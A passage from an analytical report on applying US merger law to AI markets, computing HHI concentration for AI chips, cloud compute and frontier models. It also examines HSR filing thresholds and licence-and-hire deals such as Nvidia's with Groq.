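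Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments by five chip designers in the last quarter of 2025. It measures shipments in H100 equivalents, which compare each chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations with that of Nvidia's H100.

| Designer | Shipments (H100 equivalents) | Share of all five | Share without Google and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6% | 89.2% |
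| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | – |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | – |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 4.0% |

With all five designers, the index is 4,298 + 467 + 25 + 24 + 9 = 4,823. Without Google and Amazon, it is 7,959 + 46 + 16 = 8,021. Leaving out Huawei, which sells few if any AI chips to American customers, raises the two figures to 5,109 and 8,682.

The 1982 guidelines in principle counted captive output, which a firm produces for its own use. The Department reasoned that the firm gives up what it could earn by selling this output, so it has more reason to sell if the market price rises. But the Department counted only the amount the firm would probably supply to the market within a year if the price rose by 5 percent, and it could leave out capacity already committed elsewhere. A company could therefore be in the market with almost no share. The 2023 text is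 shorter and vaguer, including vertically integrated firms to the extent that this "accurately reflects their competitive significance".

Under the 1982 rule, some but not all of Google's and Amazon's chips would usually count. The next table shows results for different portions, and its last column shows how much the index would rise if Nvidia bought AMD.

| Portion of captive chips counted | Nvidia's share | HHI | Increase if Nvidia bought AMD |
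|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 8,021 | 1,215 |
| 25% | 81.8% | 6,796 | 1,023 |
| 50% | 75.6% | 5,920 | 872 |
| 100% | 65.6% | 4,823 | 656 |

Recent events favour counting a large portion, because chips that seemed reserved for in-house use a year earlier are now partly on sale. *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to offer its Trainium chips to outside customers, and that Google's parent Alphabet sees demand from nearly 100 customers for Google's TPU chips. *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in the last week of October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first major cloud provider besides Google to offer them.

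Parekh also notes that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments are tied to TPUs. Chips sold to Anthropic count towards Google's sales, but those Anthropic has reserved are not available to another customer that wants to leave Nvidia next year. Google's share of sales could therefore overstate its ability to respond to a price rise.

Captive chips can hold down Nvidia's prices even if nobody else can buy them. A footnote in the 1982 guidelines mentions this possibility, referring to sales of a finished product that contains the captive one. If Nvidia raised its prices, developers that depend on its chips would have higher costs, and some of their customers might move to Google's Gemini models, which run on TPUs. Nvidia would then sell fewer chips. This gives merging chip companies a good argument for counting all of Google's TPU output,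 although the effect on Nvidia would be slower and weaker than that of direct competition.

The shipment figures are rough. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, gives 90 percent ranges that span a factor of about two for most of its own estimates. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia, which publishes its revenue from AI computing, and least confident about Amazon. The index with all five designers would be about 4,400 if Google's true shipments were one and a half times the Voronoi figure, and about 5,300 if they were two-thirds of it. Errors of this size cannot bring the index near 1,800, but they can easily change whether the purchase of a very small rival appears to add 100 points.

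Google has also grown quickly since 2025. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. If no other designer's shipments had grown since the end of 2025, Google would have 36 percent of the market and the index would be about 4,200. If all the others had doubled their shipments too, the index would hardly have changed. The actual index is probably between these two values.

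Counting chips rather than computing power would understate Google's growth. Broadcom's shipments doubled in computing power but rose only about 65 percent in number of chips, to roughly 800,000, because the newer chips are more powerful.

Measuring shares in dollars instead of H100 equivalents would raise Nvidia's share. Epoch values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, but has valued TPUs at the lower price Google pays Broadcom, since Google was until recently the only direct buyer. If Google and Amazon paid half as much per unit of computing power as other companies, Nvidia's share would rise from 66 to 76 percent. H100 equivalents are probably the better measure, because a customer choosing between chip designers cares about how much computing it gets. They still ignore differences in memory and software, which can make a chip with impressive specifications less useful in practice.

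### Cloud compute by revenue and by capacity

Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, up 55 percent in a year. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports the shares calculated by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm:

- Amazon Web Services has 26 percent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16.
- Alibaba and Oracle have 4 percent each, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, has 3.
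- Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce have 2 percent each.
- Twelve other companies have about 1 percent each.

The three largest providers contribute 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293 points to the index. The next six add 53 and the other twelve add 12, for a total of 1,358. Even smaller providers account for the remaining 10 percent of revenue and together could add at most about 10 points.

The cloud market is therefore less concentrated than its reputation suggests, at least by the agencies' measure. Three companies have 61 percent of revenue, but many others share the rest. A year earlier the three had 62 percent and contributed 1,410 points to the index. Their combined share barely changed, but the index fell because Google gained 3 percentage points and Amazon lost 3, which made the leaders' shares more equal.

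This level falls in the middle zone of the 1982 guidelines, where today only the 30 percent test can raise a presumption. The loss of that zone matters for cloud compute but not for chips.

Synergy Research Group's figures, however, cover a broader market than AI compute. Its *Cloud Infrastructure Services* includes rented infrastructure, platforms for building software, and private clouds hosted for one customer. Much of this is ordinary storage and computing that no developer could use to train a frontier model.

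The figures are also worldwide, but Section 7 concerns competition in the United States. Seven Chinese providers have about 10 percent of Synergy's market. Removing them and dividing the other firms' shares by 0.9 raises the index to about 1,650. This adjustment is crude, because American providers' shares at home may differ from their shares abroad. If the market were narrowed to only Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the index would be about 3,475.

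Research firms also disagree about what to count. For the third quarter of 2025, Advanced Television's *Global cloud infrastructure spend up 25% in Q3* put Google at 11 percent, while Synergy put it at 13. Google Cloud's reported revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would be 18 percent of the $168 billion total, compared with Synergy's 16 percent, presumably because Google includes products such as office software in its cloud business and Synergy does not.

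Installed capacity gives a different ranking. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. By its estimates, Microsoft had just under 3.5 million H100 equivalents, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million, which implies that Google owned about 5 million.

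| Company | Share of cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Approximate share of AI computing power owned, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 12.5% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 17.5% |
| Google | 16% | 25% |
| Meta | Not listed | 11% |
| Oracle | 4% | 5% |
| HHI of the whole market | 1,360 | 1,230 to 1,370 |

The range in the last row depends on how the other owners divide the remaining 29 percent. The two indices are almost the same, but Amazon ranks first by revenue and third by capacity, and Google the reverse. Amazon earns a great deal from services that need no AI chips, while Google uses many of its chips for its own products.

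Capacity is the better measure if a provider matters mainly because it could quickly rent out more chips when a competitor raises prices. It cannot rent out chips that are already in use or reserved, so in a shortage the agencies would want to know who controls the uncommitted chips and the new ones arriving over the next year. A provider with a quarter of all installed chips but none to spare would offer little protection to the customers of two merging rivals.

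Revenue from new customers could also be useful, because cloud customers sign long contracts and seldom switch. Nobody publishes it, but growth in total revenue is a rough substitute. The market Synergy tracks grew by about $60 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Synergy's market shares imply that Amazon and Google each won about 21 percent of this growth and Microsoft about 17 percent. Much of the growth probably came from existing customers. Even so, Google seems about as strong as Amazon in competing for new spending, although its share of total revenue is 10 points lower.

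Synergy's list also includes Anthropic, with 2 percent of revenue, and OpenAI, with about 1 percent. Their cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The revenue total may therefore count some computing twice, once when Amazon rents it to Anthropic and again when Anthropic sells its models to a customer.

### Frontier models by revenue, users and tokens

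Menlo Ventures' estimates of business spending for 2025 put Anthropic's share at 40 percent, OpenAI's at 27 and Google's at 21. These shares imply an index between 2,770 and 2,914, depending on how other developers divide the remaining 12 percent. Including consumer subscriptions could change the index considerably, because OpenAI earns much of its money from individual ChatGPT users.

Developers publish figures on users and tokens, but on different bases. OpenAI usually reports weekly users and Google monthly ones. Google's token totals have included text processed inside its own products as well as text processed for paying developers. Adding such figures together would not produce meaningful shares. The agencies could demand comparable data in an investigation, and the results might look like those of four imaginary developers:

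| Developer | Revenue | Users | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a popular chatbot | 35% | 50% | 20% |
| B, which sells mainly to businesses | 40% | 5% | 25% |
| C, with an assistant built into phones and office software | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| D, with cheap open-weight models | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| HHI | 3,250 | 4,150 | 2,550 |
| Increase if A bought B | 2,800 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Increase if B bought D | 400 | 50 | 1,500 |

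The index exceeds 1,800 in every column. A merger of A and B triggers the presumption whichever measure the agencies use. A merger of B and D triggers it by revenue and by tokens, but not by users, because each company has only 5 percent of users.

Section 4.4 gives some guidance on which measure to use. Its example for unit sales is a new, much cheaper product that takes business from expensive ones but earns relatively little. Developer D fits that description, so revenue would understate its importance. User numbers suit free chatbots, but someone who asks one question a week counts the same as a company that runs thousands of coding agents. Token counts reflect how much people use a model, but they also give a larger share to models that need more text to finish the same task. For a merger of two developers that sell mainly to businesses, revenue is probably the best starting point.

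Computing capacity might indicate which developers can train the next leading model, but even a comparison of two companies is uncertain. Epoch reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. These figures give Anthropic 42 percent of the two companies' combined capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year and OpenAI $16.3 billion, which gives Anthropic 29 percent of their combined spending.

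Epoch suggests several reasons for the gap. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many custom chips from Google and Amazon, which may cost less. The companies may also have calculated the figures differently. The estimate of Anthropic's capacity also came from a competitor writing for its own investors. Merging developers would have similar reasons to choose the figures that suited them.

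### How bookkeeping moves a share

In September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent sales projected over a full year, near $70 billion. Axios reported in October that it was about $20 billion lower. The earlier figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so the apparent drop of more than a quarter came from a change in accounting rather than a loss of customers.

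Anthropic and OpenAI have long accounted differently for sales of their models through cloud providers. If a business pays a provider $100 to use an Anthropic model, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue, and the computing cost and the provider's cut as expenses. Epoch AI explains that, before 2026, OpenAI recorded only $20 of a similar sale and did not pay for the computing. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of revenue from models that Microsoft hosts and sells.

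Epoch's estimates also show how much this could matter for Anthropic. The company had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025, of which roughly $1 billion came through cloud partners. Under OpenAI's old method, it would have recorded only about $200 million of that cloud revenue, and its total revenue would have been $3.7 billion, 18 percent lower.

Suppose OpenAI has direct sales of $50 billion, and a cloud partner sells another $20 billion of OpenAI's models. Two hypothetical competitors have sales of $70 billion and $30 billion. OpenAI wants to buy a small developer, also hypothetical, with sales of $2.2 billion.

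| Treatment of the partner's $20 billion | OpenAI's share | HHI before the merger | Increase | Presumed unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as OpenAI's sales | 40.7% | 3,610 | 104 | Yes |
| Left out | 32.9% | 3,585 | 95 | No |
| Counts as the partner's own sales | 29.0% | 2,936 | 74 | No |

The best way to count sales made through a cloud provider depends on the harm the agencies are investigating. If OpenAI buys another developer, the concern is that customers will have fewer models to choose from. A customer that uses OpenAI's model through Microsoft has still chosen OpenAI's model, so the agencies have good reason to count the whole sale as OpenAI's. If OpenAI merged with a cloud provider, the agencies would need to know who sets the price and deals with the customer, and the third row might be more accurate. In either case they should treat every developer the same way, so they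 cannot simply copy revenue from the companies' accounts.

### An index of business relationships

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much lower HHI of 0.054 for compute and hardware, and 0.036 for AI models. On the agencies' scale these would be 540 and 360 points, far below 1,800. Readers could easily mistake the hardware figure for evidence that AI hardware is a competitive market.

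The study calculates a company's "share" from business relationships, such as supply agreements, investments and partnerships, rather than from sales. The share is the company's portion of all the relationships in a category. To find them, software searched the web for news about 36 model developers and collected more than 13,000 documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then extracted the relationships these documents described. The extraction seems fairly accurate, since 45 of 50 relationships in a random sample matched their sources on every point checked, and the sources for four of the other five could not be opened.

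A count of relationships ignores their size, so a small trial of a new chip has the same weight as an order worth billions of dollars. A relationship reported in two different months counts twice, and an unreported private contract isn't counted, however large it is. In the compute category, Nvidia has about three times as many links as AMD to companies outside its cluster of closely connected firms (165 for Nvidia), but it shipped 13 times as much computing power in the last quarter of 2025.

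The index covers buyers as well as sellers, which lowers it considerably. Suppose one company sells all the world's chips to 100 customers and has one relationship with each. The market's HHI would be 10,000. But the study appears to count each relationship equally for both companies, which would give the monopolist half of the total and each customer half a percent. The index would then be 50² + 100 × 0.5² = 2,525, even though every customer depends on the same supplier.

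The compute category also doesn't resemble a relevant market. Its 740 companies do very different things. TSMC, for example, makes chips, while cloud providers rent them out. These companies mostly supply one another, and a customer couldn't switch from one to another if its price rose. Cen and colleagues caution that the measured concentration would probably be higher if they weighted companies by revenue.

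They also conclude that concentration is rising, but one of their measures shows it falling. The share of relationships held by the top tenth of companies has risen since 2023, as has the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. But they report that 1 divided by the HHI has also risen, which means the HHI has fallen. This can happen when many companies with one or two relationships join the network, which makes it more unequal but reduces the largest companies' shares.

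The data could still help the agencies with mergers that the thresholds miss. They can use a map of who supplies whom to identify developers that depend on a cloud provider or chip designer and might suffer if that supplier merged with one of their competitors.

### Four hypothetical mergers

The table applies the agencies' thresholds to four hypothetical deals. It uses Menlo's estimates for models, Synergy's revenue figures and Epoch's capacity estimates for cloud compute, and Voronoi's shipment figures for chips. The chip start-up is invented, with assumed shipments of 30,000 H100 equivalents a quarter.

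| Merger | Market | Change in HHI | HHI after merger | Merged share | Presumed unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Business spending on models | 2,160 | At least 4,930 | 67% | Yes, on both tests |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | A market twice as large | 540 | At least 1,230 | 34% | Yes, on share |
| Microsoft and Oracle | Worldwide cloud revenue | 152 | 1,510 | 23% | No |
| Microsoft and Oracle | Cloud revenue without Chinese providers | 188 | 1,837 | 26% | Yes, on the index |
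| Microsoft and Oracle | AI computing power owned | 175 | 1,400 to 1,550 | 23% | No |
| Nvidia and a chip start-up | All AI chips | 86 | 4,846 | 66% | No |
| Nvidia and a chip start-up | AI chips without Google's and Amazon's | 158 | 8,037 | 89% | Yes, on both tests |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Worldwide cloud revenue | 104 | 1,462 | 28% | No |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Cloud revenue without Chinese providers | 128 | 1,778 | 31% | Yes, on share |
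| Amazon and Anthropic | AI computing power owned | 0 | 1,230 to 1,370 | 13% | No |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Business spending on models, if Amazon has 1% | 80 | At least 2,850 | 41% | No |

A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic is the easiest case for the agencies. The agencies could double the size of the market by adding AI tools inside office software and open-weight models that businesses run themselves. If many small sellers shared the added half, the merged firm would still have more than 30 percent of the market. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to persuade a judge that the market was more than twice as large as Menlo's, or that their past shares were misleading.

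A Microsoft purchase of Oracle shows how fragile a result near the threshold can be. The deal raises no presumption when Chinese providers are included, but it does when they are removed, because the index is then 37 points over the threshold. Synergy rounds its shares to whole numbers, and if Amazon's true share were 25.5 percent instead of 26, that alone would lower the index by about 32 points. A little more rounding in the same direction would remove the presumption. A judge would be unlikely to give such a narrow margin much weight, but the agencies could define a market for AI compute alone, where the figures might be very different.

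Amazon's purchase of Anthropic would raise the index by more than 100 points in the cloud revenue figures, but only because Synergy counts Anthropic as a cloud provider. The deal would be mainly vertical, and the index would not change if shares were measured by the chips each company owns.

If Anthropic has 40 percent of model spending, its purchase by Amazon exceeds the 100-point test when Amazon's own models have more than 1.25 percent. The result also depends on whether the Claude models that Amazon sells through its cloud count as Anthropic's sales or Amazon's. Suppose these sales make up 8 of Anthropic's 40 percentage points and Amazon has no other model sales. The merger adds nothing to the index if they count as Anthropic's and 2 × 32 × 8 = 512 points if they count as Amazon's, although the merged company has 40 percent in both cases.

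Whether the agencies presume Nvidia's purchase of the chip start-up unlawful depends on whether the market includes captive output, here Google's and Amazon's chips. The start-up has 0.66 percent of shipments if those chips are counted, which is too little to trigger the presumption, and 0.90 percent if they are excluded, which is enough. The 1982 leading firm proviso would not have covered the purchase in either market, because it required the target to have a share of at least 1 percent.

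If a buyer has *a* percent of the market, a merger exceeds the 100-point test when the target has more than 50 / *a* percent. For a buyer with 80 percent, the cut-off is 0.625 percent. In a market that ships 4.5 million H100 equivalents a quarter, that is about 28,000 H100 equivalents a quarter. A dominant chip designer can therefore buy very few established rivals without having to justify the deal.

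Buying a company with no sales never exceeds the threshold, however large the buyer. Section 4.4 allows the agencies to consider foreseeable changes, so they could argue that the target's lack of sales understates its future importance. To assign a new chip designer even a 1 percent share, they would need evidence such as signed orders, reserved manufacturing capacity or Nvidia's forecasts of the business it expected to lose.

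## Which AI deals must be notified

Signed orders and internal forecasts are hard to obtain from outside a company, so the agencies usually get them through premerger notification under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act. Several of the biggest AI deals never went through this process, although they cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The buyers licensed a start-up's technology and hired its leaders, or bought non-voting shares, and the Act generally covers neither type of deal.

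### Size tests and waiting periods

The FTC adjusts the Act's thresholds each year for economic growth. The current figures come from the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) and took effect on February 17, 2026:

- If the deal is worth $133.9 million or less, the parties do not have to file.
- If it is worth more than that but no more than $535.5 million, they must file only if they are large enough themselves. As Morrison Foerster (2026) explains, one side generally needs assets or annual sales of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million.
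- Above $535.5 million they must file whatever their size, unless an exemption applies.

The value includes shares the buyer already holds. A cloud provider with $100 million of voting shares in a model developer would cross the first threshold by buying another $50 million.

The size test rarely exempts the purchase of a well-funded AI start-up, because the cash from the start-up's last funding round counts as an asset. The value test exempts far more deals. Nvidia could buy a promising chip designer for $120 million without telling the agencies. In 2021 the FTC counted 616 acquisitions worth more than $1 million that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had made over ten years without having to report them.

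When a deal qualifies, both companies send forms to the FTC and the DOJ, which agree on who will investigate. The companies must usually wait 30 days before closing, or 15 days for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. If the investigating agency needs more information, it issues a second request, a demand for documents and data that can take months to answer. Once both companies have substantially complied, the agency normally has another 30 days to decide whether to sue.

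Few reported deals receive a second request. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* records 2,006 reported transactions and 41 second requests, or 2.1 percent of the deals that could have received one. Filings have since increased to a preliminary total of 2,555 for the year to September 2026, according to Robinson (2026) in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*.

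The Justice Department's shorter version of the second request dates from July 23, 2026. According to the DOJ's *Justice Department Resumes Targeted HSR Merger Review Process*, the companies first hand over the material most likely to resolve the department's concerns. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Antitrust Division Institutionalizes Quick Escalation to Front Office* says they then meet with the division's leaders within 21 days. Within another 14 days, the division closes the case, narrows its demands or requires full compliance. Steptoe adds that the new model agreement cuts the usual period after full compliance from 90 days to 60. An AI company with a harmless deal could save months, but one whose documents raise concerns may still have to produce everything the second request demands.

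### What counts as an acquisition

The Act applies to purchases of voting securities and assets. Much of the money in AI buys something else.

| What the buyer gets | Must the parties file if the deal is large enough? |
|---|---|
| Voting shares | Yes |
| Up to 10% of the voting shares, solely as an investment | No, whatever the price |
| Non-voting shares | No |
| Notes or shares that can convert into voting shares | Not until they convert |
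| A stake in a partnership or limited liability company | Only if it brings a right to at least half the profits, or half the assets if the business closes |
| An exclusive licence | Usually, because it counts as buying an asset |
| A non-exclusive licence | No |
| Employees | No |

Voting securities currently let their holder vote for directors. Amazon and Google took non-voting shares in Anthropic, so the size of their investments did not by itself require them to file. The rule for limited liability companies applied to OpenAI's commercial arm, which was one until October 2025.

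The exemption for small passive stakes has no upper limit in dollars. A passive investor could buy 10 percent of a $500 billion developer for $50 billion without filing. To qualify, the investor must have no intention of influencing the company's basic business decisions. A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster*, a law firm analysis, lists holding a board seat and competing with the company among the facts inconsistent with passive investment. A cloud provider that sells its own models would therefore have trouble relying on the exemption to buy voting shares in another developer.

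An exclusive licence in the strict sense bars even the owner from using the technology in the licensed field, and the FTC's staff treat it much like a sale. With a non-exclusive licence, the owner can keep using the technology and license it to others, so formally it hasn't transferred the technology.

The FTC has adjusted this distinction before. In 2013 it adopted a rule for pharmaceutical patents that requires a filing when a company transfers all the commercially significant rights to a drug, even if it keeps the right to manufacture the drug for the buyer. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2015. The rule applies only to pharmaceuticals, but it suggests that the FTC can write a rule for an industry where companies often use licences in place of acquisitions.

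Hiring falls outside the Act because a company does not own its employees. This rule makes sense for ordinary recruitment but is less suited to AI start-ups, where a few dozen researchers may be worth more than all the assets on the company's balance sheet.

### Deals designed to avoid a filing

Under section 801.90 of the HSR rules, the agencies disregard any transaction or other device used to avoid the Act and look at the substance of the deal to decide whether the parties had to file.

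The agencies would have to prove both the parties' purpose and the substance of the deal. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $600 million for a start-up, and its lawyers then replace the purchase with a $590 million non-exclusive licence and a set of job offers. Emails showing that they did this only to escape review would be strong evidence of purpose, but the agencies would still have to persuade a judge that a licence and job offers amount to buying voting shares or assets. If the buyer had other reasons, such as not wanting the start-up's debts or sales staff, purpose would also be hard to prove. A&O Shearman's lawyers note that the agencies have rarely invoked the provision, despite years of strong language about it.

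The penalties are also small for the largest technology companies. A company that fails to file can owe a little over $50,000 a day, or about $19 million for a full year, which is about a tenth of one percent of a $17 billion deal. Penalties can be much larger when the government alleges many violations. Robinson reports that the investment firm KKR has a proposed $250 million settlement over alleged filing violations, with a court deadline of December 22, 2026.

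The agencies can challenge a deal under Section 7 without proving evasion, because the law applies whether or not the parties had to file. Two of the 18 transactions they acted against in fiscal year 2025 were unreported. The merger cases in the FTC and DOJ's annual report also include a dispute that resembles a licence-and-hire deal. The FTC alleges that Zillow paid its competitor Redfin to stop selling advertising for rental homes. Redfin stayed in business but no longer competed in that market.

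The agencies could use Section 7 against a licence-and-hire deal only if they showed that the buyer acquired shares or assets. Courts have long treated patents as assets, but a non-exclusive licence is a harder case. Finding a remedy would be even harder, because a judge can order a company to sell a factory but cannot order engineers to return to their former employer. A court could probably do no more than make the buyer share the technology or release the staff from agreements that stop them from leaving.

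### Four deals before Groq

The main licence-and-hire deals began in 2024. The prices below come mostly from press reports, since the companies disclosed few terms.

| Date | Buyer and start-up | What the buyer obtained | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | Non-exclusive licence; two of the three founders and most of about 70 staff | $650 million |
| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept | Non-exclusive licence; the chief executive and about two-thirds of the staff | $330 million |
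| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | Non-exclusive licence; both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | $2.7 billion |
| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | 49% of the company in non-voting shares; the founder and some staff | $14.3 billion |
| December 2025 | Nvidia and Groq | Non-exclusive licence; the founder, the president and many other staff | $17 billion or $20 billion |

Every price exceeded the basic filing threshold for its year, so buying voting control of these companies at the same price would almost certainly have required a filing.

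Inflection had built a chatbot called Pi and trained its own large models. About $620 million of Microsoft's payment was reportedly for the licence, and most of the rest was for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, left to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, and Inflection turned to selling AI tools to companies.

Britain's CMA decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, because the team and its know-how had moved together. It cleared the deal after finding that Inflection was a weak competitor. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but could not review it after a court ruling led member states to withdraw their requests for a review. In the United States, the FTC reportedly began investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a filing. The British and European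 authorities could classify the deal as a merger more easily than the FTC could, because their rules focus on whether a business has changed hands.

Adept, which was developing software agents that operate other programs, said that continuing to train its own models would have required raising a lot of money. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, gave up most of its work on training large models after its deal with Google but kept its popular app. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had designed that deal to avoid review.

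Meta's deal with Scale AI used shares instead of a licence. Scale prepares training data for AI developers, and its founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI research. Meta paid $14.3 billion for shares without voting rights, so the purchase did not trigger a filing. The economic problem with minority stakes does not depend on voting rights, however. Google and OpenAI, which had both bought data from Scale, treated it as less independent after the deal and reduced or ended their work with it within weeks.

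### Nvidia and Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a trained AI model. It says its chips do this with far less energy than Nvidia's processors. On December 24, 2025, Groq and Nvidia announced a deal giving Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia with other staff.

The price of Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq is uncertain. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts it at $17 billion, while CNBC originally reported about $20 billion. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* suggests that the larger figure may include the cost of hiring the staff, but does not confirm this. Either figure is more than twice what investors had valued Groq at a few months earlier, which is high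 for a licence that Groq can also sell to others.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia on March 19, 2026, arguing that it had acquired Groq "in all but name" (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Other companies may license Groq's designs, but the people who would have improved them now work for Nvidia, so the designs will probably fall behind. The letter also cites a report that OpenAI had discussed using Groq's chips but that the talks ended after the deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. The senators asked what share of Groq's staff Nvidia had hired and why it had not simply bought the company.

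They also relied on the rule against evasion, but their quotation replaced its references to the HSR Act with "antitrust law", which makes the rule look broader than it is. The rule determines only whether the parties should have filed and waited, not whether the deal harmed competition.

On September 9, 2026, The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. According to Reuters, the investigation began soon after the deal's announcement, and the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed" to reward entrepreneurs and benefit consumers. The Next Web points out that this defends the outcome but doesn't explain why Nvidia chose the structure. It also says the department could seek fines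 but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. The department had announced no result by early December 2026.

Even if the deal had been filed, it would probably not have triggered the structural presumption. Groq was reportedly aiming for about $500 million of revenue in 2025, while Nvidia's data-centre business sold roughly $190 billion of products that year. If Nvidia had 90 percent of the market, Groq had about 0.24 percent, and buying it would have added only 43 points to the Herfindahl index. The agencies could presume harm only if the increase passed 100 points, which would require a much narrower market. A market for inference chips would be narrow enough, for example, if those chips made up less than about two-fifths of Nvidia's sales and Nvidia still had 90 percent of that market.

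However, a filing would have given the agencies at least 30 days before the engineers moved, and some of Nvidia's documents about the deal. A second request could have produced Nvidia's forecasts of how much business it would lose to Groq. The department can demand the same documents now, but Nvidia announced a processor containing Groq's technology in March 2026, less than three months after the deal.

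Nvidia has used this structure more than once. In September 2025, it reportedly spent more than $900 million to license technology from Enfabrica, whose technology connects large groups of AI chips, and hire its chief executive. The Next Web also describes a $6 billion agreement with the AI developer Poolside, from which Nvidia hired 109 people. This pattern could help the department argue that the structure was deliberate, but Nvidia could also cite it as evidence that this is its standard, lawful way of obtaining technology quickly.

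### The fight over the filing form

While investigating unreported deals, the agencies were also losing a dispute over what companies must disclose in the deals they do report. The HSR form had changed little since 1978. In October 2024 all five FTC commissioners, including Ferguson, approved a much longer one, which took effect on February 10, 2025. It required companies to describe where their products compete and what they supply to each other, and to submit more internal documents. The supply descriptions were particularly useful for vertical AI deals.

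The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued, and on February 12, 2026, Jeremy Kernodle, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the new form. According to Milbank (2026), he found that the rule was not "necessary and appropriate" for enforcing the antitrust laws, as the HSR Act requires, and that the FTC had adopted it arbitrarily. In March an appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal, so companies went back to the old one, though they may still use the new, longer one voluntarily.

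A&O Shearman describes two reasons for the decision. First, the FTC could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the longer form would have prevented. Second, by the FTC's own estimate, only 8 percent of reported deals needed further investigation, yet every filer would bear the cost. The second reason is strong. The first sets a difficult standard, because an agency may never learn about merger harm that its form failed to reveal. Still, the FTC could have looked for examples among the mergers it let through that later raised prices.

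The choice between the old and new forms would have made no difference to the Groq deal, because the form determines what filers must disclose and separate rules determine who must file. The FTC and DOJ's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), issued on March 25, covers both the form and the filing rules. The agencies report an increase in unreported transactions that have "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". They ask whether to change the rules for non-exclusive licences and for deals that hire away a start-up's team. They raise the same concern about convertible securities, because the buyer doesn't have to file until the securities convert, and a competitor may already be gone by then.

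The agencies also ask for examples of potentially harmful deals that escaped close review, which might help them answer Kernodle's first objection. The comment period closed on May 26, and Epstein Becker Green counted only 55 comments on the public docket. In one, the Chamber objected that the agencies were starting from an illegal form.

The appeals court has paused the case until December 31, 2026. Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026) says the agencies expect to issue a new rulemaking by the end of the year, and Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* makes clear that this would be a proposal, not a finished rule. A&O Shearman's lawyers expect the final version to take effect in early to mid-2028, based on how long earlier changes took. An AI start-up could be founded, become a serious competitor and lose its team in a licence-and-hire deal before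 then.

### Copies for the states

Washington and Colorado now require some companies to send their attorneys general a copy of the federal merger notification form when they file it. The laws apply to companies based in the state and to those with substantial in-state sales of the products involved in the deal. They add no waiting period or approval requirement, but they let state lawyers start work much earlier. California will require filings from 2027.

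Though few, these states matter for AI because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters in Washington, and Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have theirs in California. A state could challenge a merger that the federal agencies have allowed, as a group of states did with T-Mobile and Sprint. But the Washington and Colorado laws only require companies to give the state a copy of their federal filing, so if a licence-and-hire deal needs no federal filing, the companies don't have to notify either state.

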